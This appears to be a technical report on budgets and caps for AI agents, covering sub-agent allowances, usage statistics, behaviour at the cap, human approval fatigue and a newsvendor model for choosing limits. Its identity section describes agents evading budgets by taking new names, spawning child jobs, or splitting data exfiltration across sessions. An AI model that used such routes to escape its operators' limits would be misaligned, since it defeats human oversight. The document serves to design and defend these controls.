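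There are two common ways to keep a parent agent and its sub-agents within a shared budget. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, subtracts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's, so they cannot both spend it. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent that gave its sub-agent −50 units gained 50. *Agent libOS* instead charges each action to the agent that takes it and to every agent above it in the chain. Subtracting the allowance guarantees the sub-agent its share, but any part it doesn't need sits idle. Charging every agent in the chain avoids idle allowances, but one sub-agent can use up budget that the others need. *AESP* (2026), a design for agents that make payments, both reserves the sub-agent's limit and debits its spending from the parent.

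In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) applies a similar rule to damage. Each resource has a blast value between 0 and 1 for how much harm an action on it could do, and each agent has a ceiling on the total. The agent can act on a resource only if it has permission and the resource's blast value is no more than what remains of the agent's ceiling. A sub-agent never has wider permissions or a higher ceiling than its parent, and whatever the parent has already used counts against the sub-agent's ceiling from the start. A sub-agent therefore can never reach a resource that its parent could not.

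Suppose the parent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.6, leaving 0.4. A sub-agent with a ceiling of 0.8 starts with its parent's count of 0.6, so it has 0.2 left. If its count started at zero, it would have 0.8 left, twice as much as its parent.

Muruaga's theorem compares each agent only with the one above it, so it does not limit the total for several sub-agents of the same parent. Ten sub-agents with 0.2 left each could together use 2.0, five times what their parent had left, unless their use is also counted together. Operators therefore need both the conservation law and the blast-radius rule.

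### Identity decides which budget applies

A budget limits an agent only if the software knows which agent is acting. In Malhotra's example, an agent uses up the budget for "Sachin", calls itself "Sachin two" and receives a new budget. If the cap is 20 deletions per name, an agent using ten names can make 200 deletions, as many as in the original accident.

Malhotra's proxy prevents this by supplying the identity itself. When an agent starts a job on the cluster, the cluster labels the job with the same identity, and any child jobs inherit the label. Otherwise, an agent could get around its budget by starting a child job to do the deleting. The proxy can also attach a session number, which helps an engineer find the session that is causing trouble.

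A session number is useful for tracing but a poor basis for a budget, because each new session would bring a new allowance. Muruaga's system has a related weakness because it keeps a separate history for each session. It blocks an agent from reading confidential data and then sending it outside the company, but in a test, an attacker evaded the block by reading the data in one session and sending it in another.

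Redpanda's *Set Up Budgets*, documentation for a commercial system that manages agents, describes a budget tied to the agent's registered name. If someone deletes an agent and recreates it under the same name, the new agent inherits the old one's spending for that budget period. An agent registered under a different name gets its own budget, so anyone who can register agents can also create budgets. *AESP* prevents this by requiring a person to sign for each new sub-agent.

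### Separate pools or a common pool

Redpanda's default budget gives each agent a separate pool. If the default is $100 a month, two agents can spend $200 in total and fifty can spend $5,000. An operator can set a higher or lower limit for a particular agent with a per-agent override, which is a standing setting, unlike the case-by-case overrides in earlier sections. Adding one partway through the month does not erase what the agent has already spent.

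This arrangement keeps one agent from using up another's money, but it doesn't limit the total, which rises whenever someone adds an agent. It also covers only spending on language models. If the system cannot read the budgets or the current spending, it lets the request through. That may be reasonable for a model bill, but a system that budgets irreversible actions should refuse the request instead.

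A shared budget limits total use but lets one agent use up what the others need. In one of Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulations, a malfunctioning workflow used so much of the shared budget that a healthy one completed only 48% of its work. Limiting each workflow to 60% of the total raised this to 89%.

An operator can combine the two approaches by giving each agent a ceiling within a common pool. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested a ceiling of 5% of the total, which would be $12,500 for the purchasing firm. The table compares the options for the firm's fifty agents, with each order charged at 52% of its value.

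| Arrangement | Largest total charge | Largest single order | Most that one faulty agent can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limits, one $50,000 order each | $1.3 million | $50,000 | $26,000 |
| Equal split | $250,000 | About $9,600 | $5,000 |
| Common pool, $50,000 limit per order | $250,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| Common pool, $12,500 ceiling per agent | $250,000 | About $24,000 | $12,500 |

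The ceilings in the last row add up to $625,000, which is safe because every order must also fit in the common pool. They let each agent spend two and a half times as much as an equal split would. The median order of $15,000 now fits, while orders above $24,000 need approval. Starvation is still possible, since twenty agents spending up to their ceilings at once would leave nothing in the pool for the other thirty.

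## How much agents use when they work properly

The purchasing firm's ceiling of $12,500 per agent leaves room for ordinary business because a median order of $15,000 uses only about $7,800 of it. Operators need to make this kind of comparison for any cap, so they need to know how much agents use when nothing has gone wrong. Most published records come from coding agents. Their runs are typically short, but a few are many times longer, which makes a cap hard to set.

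### Percentiles and heavy tails

Suppose a coding agent has finished 20 runs, all of them proper work, with these numbers of tool calls:

4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10, 11, 12, 14, 16, 20, 28, 60, 240

A percentile is the smallest number of calls that was enough for a given share of the runs. The median, or 50th percentile, is 9 calls. The 90th percentile is 28, because 18 of the 20 runs used 28 calls or fewer, and the 95th is 60. The mean is about 24, which is higher than the number of calls in 17 of the 20 runs, because the longest run made nearly half of all the calls.

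A cap of 28 calls would stop two good runs. Raising it to 60 would let one of them finish, and raising it to 240 would let both finish, but a stuck run could then also make 240 calls.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the share of runs longer than *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as *x* grows. Twenty runs are too few to test for that, but they show its practical effect. A new run in this set makes 24 calls on average. Runs that pass 10 calls make another 40 on average, and runs that pass 20 make another 89. A run that reaches the cap is therefore often far from finished, and a small increase in the cap won't be enough to let it finish.

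### How long coding agents work

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from Claude Code, its coding agent, and from the company's API, which customers' own programs use to call Claude. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but on the API they could see only individual tool calls, without linking them into sessions.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. It calls this stretch of work a turn, although one turn may include many passes through the agent loop. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests two possible reasons for the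 fall. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which may have made the sessions more varied, and people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to narrower tasks at work.

At the January peak, one stretch in 1,000 lasted at least 60 times as long as the median. A team that sends its agents 2,000 prompts a day would see about two such stretches daily. The 99.9th percentile had almost doubled, but the team could have missed this because nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same. A 30-minute limit would have stopped fewer than one stretch in 1,000 in September, but more than one in 1,000 in January.

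Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each prompt led to about 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. In typical sessions, prompts led to about 5 actions for novices at the task and about 12 for experts, so a cap based on novices' usage would hold experts back.

*TraceLab* (2026) analyzed recorded sessions with coding agents and found that each request led to 11 tool calls on average. Sessions averaged just over 9 requests, but the 99th percentile was 137. A session with 137 requests of average size would make about 1,500 tool calls, compared with about 100 in an average session.

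None of these records is limited to agents that were working properly. Stuck agents account for some of the long stretches, and users sometimes cut good runs short by interrupting them. Time is also an imperfect measure of usage, because a faster model can do the same work in fewer minutes. The study of 400,000 sessions leaves out non-interactive use, where nobody is at the keyboard and a budget matters most. Anthropic describes that use as a substantial share of activity.

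### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, but they can turn this off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of stretches of work, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

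The first increase shows that people more often let the agent act without checking first. The second suggests that many of them still watch and step in when they want a change. Anthropic interprets the two together as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work. That is plausible, though experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. Neither figure measures whether people step in soon enough. The cleanup agent deleted 200 jobs in 90 seconds, and a cap may be the only control that works at that speed when actions are approved automatically.

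People also tend to oversee agents less on complicated work, where runs are likely to be long. On the API, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones.

The reasons for interruptions give only a rough idea of how often runs go wrong. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions and attributed 17% to the agent being slow, hanging or excessive. At interruption rates of 5% to 9%, about one stretch of work in every 65 to 120 was interrupted for this reason. This is a poor estimate of the rate of runaway runs, because slow work may be good, and an agent quickly deleting the wrong files would not look slow.

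### How many actions are irreversible

Anthropic also had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from the API. Claude labeled 0.8% of them, about 8,000, as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In customer-service tests by Cuadron and colleagues, 14% to 18% of steps were state-changing actions. The two samples differ in many ways, but one reason for the gap is that people can undo many changes.

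Such a low figure supports a tight limit on irreversible actions, but it averages over very different agents. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the sampled calls, and sampling by call gives more weight to agents that make many calls. An agent that answers customers might send an email with every tenth call. A limit of one irreversible action per 100 calls would suit the average agent but block the customer service agent's second email.

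Some classifications are wrong because Claude had only the context of each call, which did not show whether a financial trade, for example, was real or simulated. The researchers also could not link calls into sessions, so they could not count the irreversible actions in a single run, which is the number an operator needs to set a cap.

### Running the same task again

Real sessions differ in what people ask for. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much usage varies when the task stays the same. The researchers ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with tests that check each fix. Each model tried every problem four times, for 16,000 runs in all. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.2, three versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which newer models have since overtaken.

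Token use varied by up to 30 times between runs on the same problem. On average, though, the highest of a model's four runs on a problem used about twice as many tokens as the lowest.

Using more tokens barely improved the success rate. Of the four runs, the one that used the second-fewest tokens succeeded slightly more often than the one that used the fewest, and after that the success rate levelled off. The runs that used the most tokens repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. A cap would remove some of this waste, but it would also stop some runs that would have succeeded, because the longer runs still succeeded about as often as the others.

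Token counts also exaggerate differences in run length, because the software resends the whole conversation to the model on every round. If each round adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, 10 rounds send 55,000 tokens in total and 20 rounds send 210,000, nearly four times as many.

Bai and colleagues then asked each agent to inspect a problem and estimate its token use without attempting a fix. The best correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, which explains only about 15% of the variation. All the models tended to guess too low, and two of the Claude models spent more than twice as much on the estimate as on the task. Caps based on such estimates would stop a lot of good work, although a high estimate could still serve as an early warning.

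### Do the two token studies disagree?

*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) appears to contradict this. Repeating a task with identical instructions produced a spread of only 1.34 times, and Smékal calls the cost "cheaply predictable". The experiment consisted of 2,700 runs of one model, Kimi K3, on five problems from SWE-bench Verified. Each problem had 12 versions of the instructions and three levels of thinking effort (how much the model reasons before it acts), with 15 repeats of each combination.

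The two spreads are different statistics. The 1.34 is a geometric standard deviation, which measures scatter around a typical run as a factor. If costs follow a log-normal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve), about two-thirds of runs cost between 1/1.34 and 1.34 times the typical amount. The largest and smallest of four draws from a bell curve are 2.06 standard deviations apart on average. With Smékal's spread, the most expensive of four runs would therefore typically cost

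1.34<sup>2.06</sup> ≈ 1.8 times as much as the cheapest.

That is close to the factor of about 2 that Bai and colleagues report, so on ordinary variation the studies agree.

The factor of 30 is the maximum over a study with 4,000 combinations of model and problem. If all of them had Smékal's spread, the most extreme would show a factor of only five or six, so some combinations must vary far more, unless the 30 compares two different models. Bai and colleagues say only that the runs were on the same task. The difficulty of the problems probably accounts for part of the difference. The agent solved four of Smékal's five problems at least 98% of the time, while the larger study included 100 problems that no model solved, and its usage varied more on problems where usage was high. The 1.34 is therefore a good guide to work that an agent nearly always completes, but is probably too low for work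 at the edge of its ability.

Prediction also means something different in the two studies. Smékal predicted the cost of a problem from the other four, with a median error of 161%. After one trial run on the problem itself, which cost 11 cents, the median error for the other instructions and effort levels fell to 36%. Ten trial runs reduced it only to 25%. Neither study found a good way to forecast an unfamiliar task before running it, but an operator can learn a lot from one run. If an agent does the same job every hour, the operator can use its regular runs instead of a special trial.

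The operator would have to multiply Smékal's one-run prediction by 1.9 to cover the average cost of 90% of the combinations. Covering 90% of single runs takes a larger multiplier because runs also vary around their average. It is about 2.1 if this variation and the error in predicting the average are independent and log-normal.

Even a limit well above typical usage can stop good work. Smékal first limited runs to 60 passes through the loop, although the median run took between 12 and 38, depending on the problem. The limit stopped 112 runs, most often those with sparse instructions. Smékal repeated them with a limit of 120 passes, and 108 succeeded. The repeats were fresh attempts, so they don't prove that the original runs would have succeeded, but they show that the agent could do the work. The first set of records alone would have shown no run longer than 60 passes.

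An operator can also revise a forecast during a run. *TokenCast* (2026) describes a method that updates the expected remaining token use after each model call, without asking a language model for an estimate. The updated forecast could warn a user of a large bill. Letting it raise the cap automatically would be risky, because a looping agent may look like one with a lot of work left.

### Separate limits for different work

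Smékal's results also show which differences between runs matter most for cost:

| What differs between runs | Difference in cost |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Usually within a factor of 1.34 of the typical run |
| Instructions, cheapest to most expensive version | 1.6 to 2.1 times |
| Thinking effort, lowest to highest | 4.8 times |
| Problem, cheapest to most expensive | 10 times |

The task and the effort setting affect how much an agent uses far more than chance does. Amplifying's product profile *Claude Code* reports that, on one set of coding tasks, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 cost $4.62 per task at maximum effort and $1.60 at medium.

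A single cap for all tasks therefore fits few of them. Suppose 95% of an agent's runs are small fixes that take at most 20 calls, and 5% are migrations, which move a program to a new system and take 150 to 400 calls. The 95th percentile of all runs is at most 20 calls, so a cap at that level would stop every migration. A cap of 400 would let the migrations finish, but it would also let a stuck fix make 20 times as many calls as a fix should need. Separate caps of 20 and 400 would let both kinds of task finish and stop a stuck fix after 20 calls.

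Recorded usage is a better basis than human judgement of difficulty for dividing tasks into types. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a developer, and these estimates match the agents' token use only loosely. Bai and colleagues found that 6.7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The agent should not choose the type itself, since calling a fix a migration would give it 380 extra calls.

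Each model needs its own limits too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem on average than GPT-5. Switching models can also change which cap stops a run first. In Amplifying's figures, Claude Code took 42 minutes per task with Kimi K2.6 and 9 minutes with Opus 4.8 at medium effort, but Kimi cost less than half as much. A time limit that suits Opus would stop much of Kimi's work well before it reached a spending cap that suits Opus.

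### How quickly usage records age

In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* put the average cost of Claude Code at $6 per developer per day, with 90% of users below $12. By August 2026, Anthropic gave an average of $13 per active day for business customers, with 90% of users below $30. Part of the increase may be because "per active day" excludes days without use. Even so, a company that set a $12 daily cap in mid-2025 to cover 90% of developers would have had a cap below the average a year later.

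New features can change usage more abruptly. Anthropic estimates that a team of Claude Code agents uses about seven times as many tokens as a standard session when the agents plan their work before starting.

A company's total usage can grow much faster than the usage of individual runs. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the value of Claude use inside Anthropic, at list prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, doubling about once a month. Few companies will see anything like this growth, which combines more users, more agents and more work for each of them. A company-wide cap would have needed to rise just as fast, but a cap per run might have needed much less adjustment.

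The mix of work also changes. Between October 2025 and April 2026, fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of Claude Code sessions, while writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic also estimates that the average session's work became 27% more valuable. A changing mix can move a percentile even if no single kind of task has changed. Suppose all runs are either fixes, which take at most 20 calls, or data analyses, which take about 60. If analyses grow from 10% to 20% of runs, the 85th percentile jumps from at most 20 calls to about 60. Separate records for each type would show that neither has changed.

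If usage rises within one type of task, people may be giving the agent harder work, or a new model may be repeating itself. The call counts can look the same in both cases, so someone has to read a few of the longest runs to tell which it is.

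## What a budget that is too tight costs

Smékal's limit of 60 passes stopped over a hundred coding runs, and nearly all of them succeeded when repeated with a higher limit. How much harm a tight limit does depends partly on what the software does when the agent reaches it. A low limit may do very little harm if the agent can hand in what it has finished, or if a person answers its request within two minutes. The same limit does much more harm if it leaves a customer charged for a ticket that the agent never booked.

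### What the software does at the cap

Suppose the cleanup agent, whose budget holds up to 20 deletions and refills at 20 an hour, finds 30 unused jobs after a busy week. It deletes 20, and the next deletion is refused. The software could respond in four ways, which also differ in what they allow if a broken filter selects 200 jobs by mistake.

| Response at the cap | 30 unused jobs | 200 jobs selected by mistake |
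|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | 10 jobs remain until someone raises the cap or starts a new run | 20 deletions |
| Slowing down | The last 10 deletions take half an hour | 20 deletions at once, then one every three minutes |
| Partial result | The agent reports 20 deletions and lists the 10 jobs left | 20 deletions, and a list that may reveal the fault |
| Request to a person | The agent waits for an answer, then deletes 10 | 20 deletions, or 200 if the person approves without checking |

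Docker's agent ends a run when it crosses its budget and shows a message with the amount spent and the setting to raise, such as `budgets.shell-work.max_cost`. When a run reaches the iteration limit instead, the software offers to continue. Someone has to edit the configuration file to go past a budget. This makes people less likely to raise the cap on reflex, but a run that stops at two in the morning may have to wait until nine, even if it needed only another ten cents. Docker records budget stops separately from normal finishes and errors, so an operator can count how many runs the cap ended.

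AWS recommends slowing an agent down as its spending approaches the daily limit. Suppose an agent is allowed 1,000 calls between 9:00 and 17:00, and on a busy day it makes 150 an hour. With a hard stop, it runs out at 15:40. If the software instead halves the pace once the agent has used 80% of its allowance, the slowdown starts at 14:20 and the last 200 calls last until 17:00. The agent makes 1,000 calls either way, but slowing down lets it still handle an urgent task that arrives at 16:00. Slowing helps much less when the agent is stuck in a loop, because the loop still uses up the 1,000 calls, just a little later.

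A warning below the cap gives people a chance to raise the cap before it blocks anyone. Fastly's *Cap what your team spends on AI with AI Runtime Control*, a tutorial for a product that meters AI use, describes a monthly limit of $400 per engineer, with a warning at $300. At $300, the account's administrators get an email and work continues. At $400, the engineer's requests fail until the next month unless an administrator raises or removes the limit. Fastly advises setting the limit at an amount "you're willing to interrupt someone over".

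The time between the warning and the stop is the gap between the two limits divided by the rate of spending. An engineer who spends $25 a working day triggers the warning after 12 days and the stop after 16, so the administrators have four working days to decide. A runaway agent that spends $50 an hour crosses the same gap in two hours, possibly overnight. Fastly adds a limit of 500 requests a minute to catch such agents. At one cent a request, an agent could still spend $5 a minute under that limit and cross the gap in 20 minutes.

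A run that ends at its cap can still be useful if the software lets the agent submit what it has. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sets of six problems that shared one budget. When an agent with tools used up its budget, the software blocked further work but still accepted its answers. In the version without tools, the model wrote one long reply, which the software cut off at the token limit. Every model in that version did worse on the sixth problem than on the first, at both budget sizes, even though the problems were in random order. More of the later answers were missing or cut short.

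Saving progress and writing a summary should not count towards the cap, or should have a small allowance of their own. Otherwise an agent that has done 90% of a job may have no actions left to report it.

### Stopping halfway through a payment or migration

A tight budget can stop an agent partway through work that is worse half done than not started. Suppose an agent moves a customer to a later flight by cancelling the old booking, charging the fare difference and booking the new seat. If it has only two actions left, it cancels and charges, and then the software blocks the booking, so the customer has paid and has no seat. If another run picks up the task with a fresh budget, it may charge the customer again. If the software had stopped the agent before the cancellation, the customer would still have the original flight and would only have had to wait longer for an answer.

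Migrations carry the same risk. If an agent stops after converting half of a company's database tables to a new format, neither the old version of the program nor the new one may be able to read all of them.

Checking the budget only between turns does not prevent a run from ending partway through a task. Docker's time limit, for instance, never interrupts a tool that is already running. If an agent has to make a charge and then a booking, the charge will go through, but the run can still end before the booking.

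The remedy is to reserve budget for the whole sequence before its first action. Here the agent submits a list of three actions: cancel, charge and book. If the list exceeds what remains of the budget, or of any separate limit on payments or bookings, the software refuses the whole list or asks a person before anything changes. If the list fits, the software sets aside three actions that only the items on the list can use.

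Exposure stays the same because the reserved actions come out of the same cap. But long reservations can also block good work, because an agent that reserves 15 actions and needs only three keeps the other 12 unavailable until it finishes.

Ye and Tan use a similar rule for whole runs. A run starts only if the resources it needs are available, and these are then reserved for it. Language-model tokens are harder to reserve, and Ye and Tan list a guaranteed token reservation among the features that model providers still lack. If the agent has to ask the model for each action, it may run out of tokens between the charge and the booking. The software can avoid this by carrying out the approved list without calling the model again.

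When nobody knows in advance how many steps a long job will take, the operator can reserve enough of the budget to undo what the agent has done. With a cap of 100 writes, and one write needed to undo each change, the software would have to halt an unfinished job after 50 changes to keep half the budget in reserve. Putting the irreversible step last often takes less of the budget. If the agent copies all the data, checks the copy and only then deletes the original, a stop at any point before the deletion leaves the original intact.

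### A coding experiment with and without limits

Ye and Tan measured how much less often an agent system succeeds under limits. They used 70 programming problems, 31 easy and 39 of medium difficulty. One agent wrote code, and a second tested it and either approved it or asked for a revision. The agents tried each problem twice. In the limited run, they had at most 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and their prompts showed how much of each they had used. In the other run, they had no token limit, up to six rounds of revision, and no information about resources.

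| | Without a token limit | With limits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens per problem | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Mean rounds | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Mean model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 42 (60.0%) | 37 (52.9%) |

The limited runs used 90% fewer tokens and solved five fewer problems. Ye and Tan report that the difference in success was not significant (p = 0.13), but this does not show that the limits were harmless. It means that if the limits had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 13% of such experiments.

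With only 70 problems, the experiment could easily miss a real loss. If Ye and Tan used a paired test, their p-value is consistent with the agents solving eight problems only without the limits and three only with them. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the limits would then run from a gain of about 2 percentage points to a loss of about 16. If the true loss were 7 points, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result only about a third of the time. Raising that to the usual 80% would take about 240 problems.

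The saving in tokens is too large to be chance (p = 0.0007), but the token cap cannot have caused it, because no run reached the cap of 50,000. The 70 limited runs used a mean of 3,461 tokens, with a standard deviation of about 3,200 (calculated from the published variance), so no single run can have used more than about 30,000. The saving must have come from the lower limit on rounds, the different prompts or both. Halving the number of calls accounts for only part of it, because tokens per call also fell by 80%, from about 3,800 to 770. Shorter conversations explain some of that fall, since each call resends less text, and the prompts may explain some of the rest.

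If the results are taken at face value, the limits saved about 2.2 million tokens and lost five solutions, or roughly 436,000 tokens per lost solution. At $1 per million tokens, the limits are worth using only if a solution is worth less than 44 cents.

The effect of running out of time is clearer in another of their experiments, on 50 logic puzzles. With a 30-second limit and no extended reasoning, the agent solved 35 puzzles and ran out of time on 13. With 90 seconds and medium reasoning, it solved 43 and ran out of time on five. It solved eight more puzzles and had eight fewer timeouts, so the longer limit may account for the whole difference, although the reasoning level also changed. The 30-second limit stopped about one run in four, even though it was more than four times the average time Ye and Tan report for that setting.

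Limits sometimes help a run succeed. In a test with 24 crisis-communication tasks, an agent without limits kept evaluating its draft for one task and never submitted it. The agent with limits completed that task.

### How models behave when they know the budget

Several studies from 2026 found that models were poor at planning their work to fit a known budget. In principle, an agent that planned well would suffer less harm from a tight cap.

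Lin and colleagues used recordings of five models working without a budget on box-pushing puzzles, search questions, software problems and a simulated warehouse. Each model went through its own recordings step by step and predicted a range for the budget it still needed. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the ranges that missed were more often too low than too high.

The models also recognised failure late. On runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget had gone, and most warnings came in the last fifth of the run. Stopping each run at the first declaration that the task was impossible would still have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model. But it would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some declarations were wrong. The study tested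 how well models assess a budget when judging recordings, so it doesn't show how they work under one.

Wang and colleagues gave models a shared budget for each test of six problems in mathematics, programming or abstract reasoning. The model knew the size of the budget, which was 20% or 80% of what it had used without a limit. The researchers also ran each problem separately and calculated the best score the model could have reached by dividing the budget differently. Across six models, this ideal score was higher than the actual score in 71 of 72 comparisons and equal in the other.

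The ideal division uses results that no agent could know in advance, so a gap is to be expected, but its size varied widely. With tools and the tighter budget, Claude Opus 4.8 matched the ideal score in mathematics, at 4.46 problems out of six, while GPT-5.5 solved 1.80 of the abstract problems against an ideal of 4.92. Without tools, at the looser budget, even an equal split beat the models' own division for three of the six models according to the paper's abstract, or four according to its main text. This comparison somewhat favors the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any of several separate attempts succeeded within that problem's share of the budget.

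The reasons for lost points changed with the size of the budget. At the tighter budget, four of the six models with tools lost points most often because they had spent the budget on other problems. At the looser budget, four models lost points most often because they stopped after partial progress on problems they had solved when given them alone. A visible limit may therefore lead an agent to leave work unfinished before it reaches the limit, and an operator who counts only refusals would miss that loss.

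In *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the prompt stated a budget but nothing enforced it. Models had 500 questions, a search tool and $10,000 to spend, and the researchers varied the price of a search. At $50 each, the money covered 200 searches. The prompt gave the price, the budget and the number of searches so far. Most models searched less when the price rose, but they systematically overspent. None of them controlled its spending when the prompt left out the number of searches remaining, even though they could work it out with one subtraction and one division. The models named in these results are open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better.

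A hard cap stops an agent from making too many calls, but it does not make the agent choose the right ones. Some of the blocked calls would not have helped. When GPT-OSS-120B answered 500 questions without searching, 150 of its answers were already highly accurate, and forcing it to search made 48 of those worse. But searching improved 154 of the other 350.

Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier on each model's internal activity to predict which questions the model could not answer well without searching. Reserving a limited number of searches for those questions usually worked better than granting the model's requests in order until the searches ran out. With enough searches for 40% of the questions, the accuracy score of Google's Gemma model rose from 0.67 to 0.71. The method needs the whole list of questions in advance, so it suits a nightly batch better than an agent that discovers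 its tasks as it works.

### The cost of asking a person

When an agent reaches its cap, a request to a person can save good work, but it takes up that person's attention. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents have to ration their questions. Eight models handled customer-service and shopping tasks for simulated users, who revealed their preferences only when asked. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session. Each question counted as one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if the agent could have done without it.

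| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Share of total score kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The last two columns differ because agents that asked nothing already scored about 35 out of 100, compared with 49 for agents that could ask freely. A limit of one question removes half of the gain from asking, even though it lowers the total score by a much smaller fraction.

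Telling the agents to ask sparingly cut the attention cost by only 16%, so the enforced limit worked much better than the instruction. The right limit also depends on the model. With no limit on the telecom tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions per session and gained 31.9 points from them, while GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained 5.5. Checking each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers cut the attention cost by another 13% under the same limits and lowered scores only slightly.

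These results apply only indirectly to permission requests. Zhang and colleagues did not count confirmations that the company's rules required, and an agent that had used up its questions carried on without an answer. Carrying on is tolerable when the agent doesn't know which colour the customer prefers, but an agent that can no longer ask for permission to delete more jobs must leave them alone.

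In the same study, two people compared 60 pairs of conversations that contained equal numbers of questions. When they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75% of the time. Whether the questions were worth asking mattered most, and their length made little difference. This suggests that an agent should send fewer requests and include more information in each, such as the names of the ten extra jobs, their owners and its reason for deleting them.

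When an agent often asks to exceed its budget, approval can become a formality. If the cleanup agent reaches its cap three times a working day and the extra deletions are always correct, the engineer on call will approve about 60 requests in a month without finding a fault. Many people would stop reading them. Suppose the filter then breaks and selects 200 jobs, and each approval allows another 20 deletions. An engineer who reads 90% of requests, and spots the fault on reading one, will let the agent delete about 22 jobs on average, compared with about 89 for an engineer who reads 20%. If a single approval lifts the cap for the rest of the run, the averages rise to 38 and 164.

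An approval should therefore extend the budget by a small amount instead of removing it. Even then, 89 is probably too low for the inattentive engineer, because the calculation treats each decision to read a request as independent, and someone who approves one request unread is likely to do the same with the next.

People may also switch the limit off, as experienced Claude Code users often do with approvals. Fastly's administrators can remove a limit as easily as raise it. With Docker, restarting the agent's server resets the counters to zero, even if the agent then resumes the old conversation. If a team gets tired of a cap of 20 and removes it, the next broken filter can delete all 200 jobs. A cap of 40 that the team was willing to keep would have stopped the deletions at 40.

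## Choosing the first limit

A team that removes a cap of 20 actions because it blocks too much work has judged, perhaps without thinking about it, that blocking the work does more harm than the accidents would. An operator can make the same comparison with numbers before the agent starts by estimating how often runs go wrong, how much harm each action in a faulty run does, and how much harm it does to block an action the agent needed.

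### Balancing the two costs

Let *p* be the chance that a run goes wrong. Assume that a faulty run uses the whole cap, at a loss of *d* per action. In every other run the agent does proper work and needs *N* actions, a number that varies from run to run, and each needed action beyond the cap costs *c*. With a cap of *K*, the expected cost of a run is

*pdK* + (1 − *p*) × *c* × (average number of needed actions beyond *K*).

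Raising the cap by one action adds *pd* to the first term. It also saves *c* whenever a good run needs that extra action, which takes (1 − *p*)*c* × P(*N* > *K*) off the second term. Raising the cap pays until the two amounts are equal, so the best cap satisfies

P(*N* > *K*) = *pd* / ((1 − *p*)*c*).

The left side is the share of legitimate runs that need more than the cap.

Suppose one run in 1,000 goes wrong, and a blocked action costs $5, which is five minutes' work for a reviewer who costs $60 an hour. The best cap then depends on the damage per action:

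| Loss per action in a faulty run | Share of good runs above the best cap | Best cap |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1% | 99th percentile of need |
| $500 | 10% | 90th percentile of need |
| $5,000 or more | All of them | Zero |

At $5,000, even one unapproved action causes an expected $5.00 of damage and saves slightly less than that, so the cap is zero and a person has to approve every action.

This is the newsvendor problem from operations research, the mathematical study of planning decisions. A newspaper seller pays a wholesale price for each copy before knowing how many people will want one. One more copy is worth buying if the retail price times the chance of selling it exceeds the wholesale price. For one more unit of an action budget's cap, *pd* corresponds to the wholesale price and (1 − *p*)*c* to the retail price. *The Newsvendor Problem*, an online tutorial, traces the idea to Edgeworth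 in 1888 and its formal treatment to Arrow, Harris and Marschak in 1951.

A course note from MIT OpenCourseWare describes a shop that buys Christmas ornaments at $55, sells them at $80 and marks leftovers down to $40. The shop loses $15 on each unsold ornament and forgoes $25 of profit on each missed sale, so another ornament is worth ordering if the chance of selling it is at least 15/(15 + 25), or 37.5%. The shop has a 55% chance of selling a seventh ornament and a 25% chance of selling an eighth, so it should order seven.

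The formula minimizes the average cost, which may not be enough for an operator who could not survive the worst case. With *d* = $500 and a cap of 28, a single faulty run can cost $14,000. If the operator can bear a loss of only $5,000, the cap can be no higher than 10, whatever the formula gives.

Adding one unit to the capacity of a refilling budget lets a faulty agent take one extra action in total, but adding one unit to the hourly refill lets it take an extra action for every hour that nobody responds. If people take eight hours to respond, the extra unit of refill allows eight extra actions, so the refill rate should be closer to normal use than the capacity is.

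### What happens when *p* is wrong

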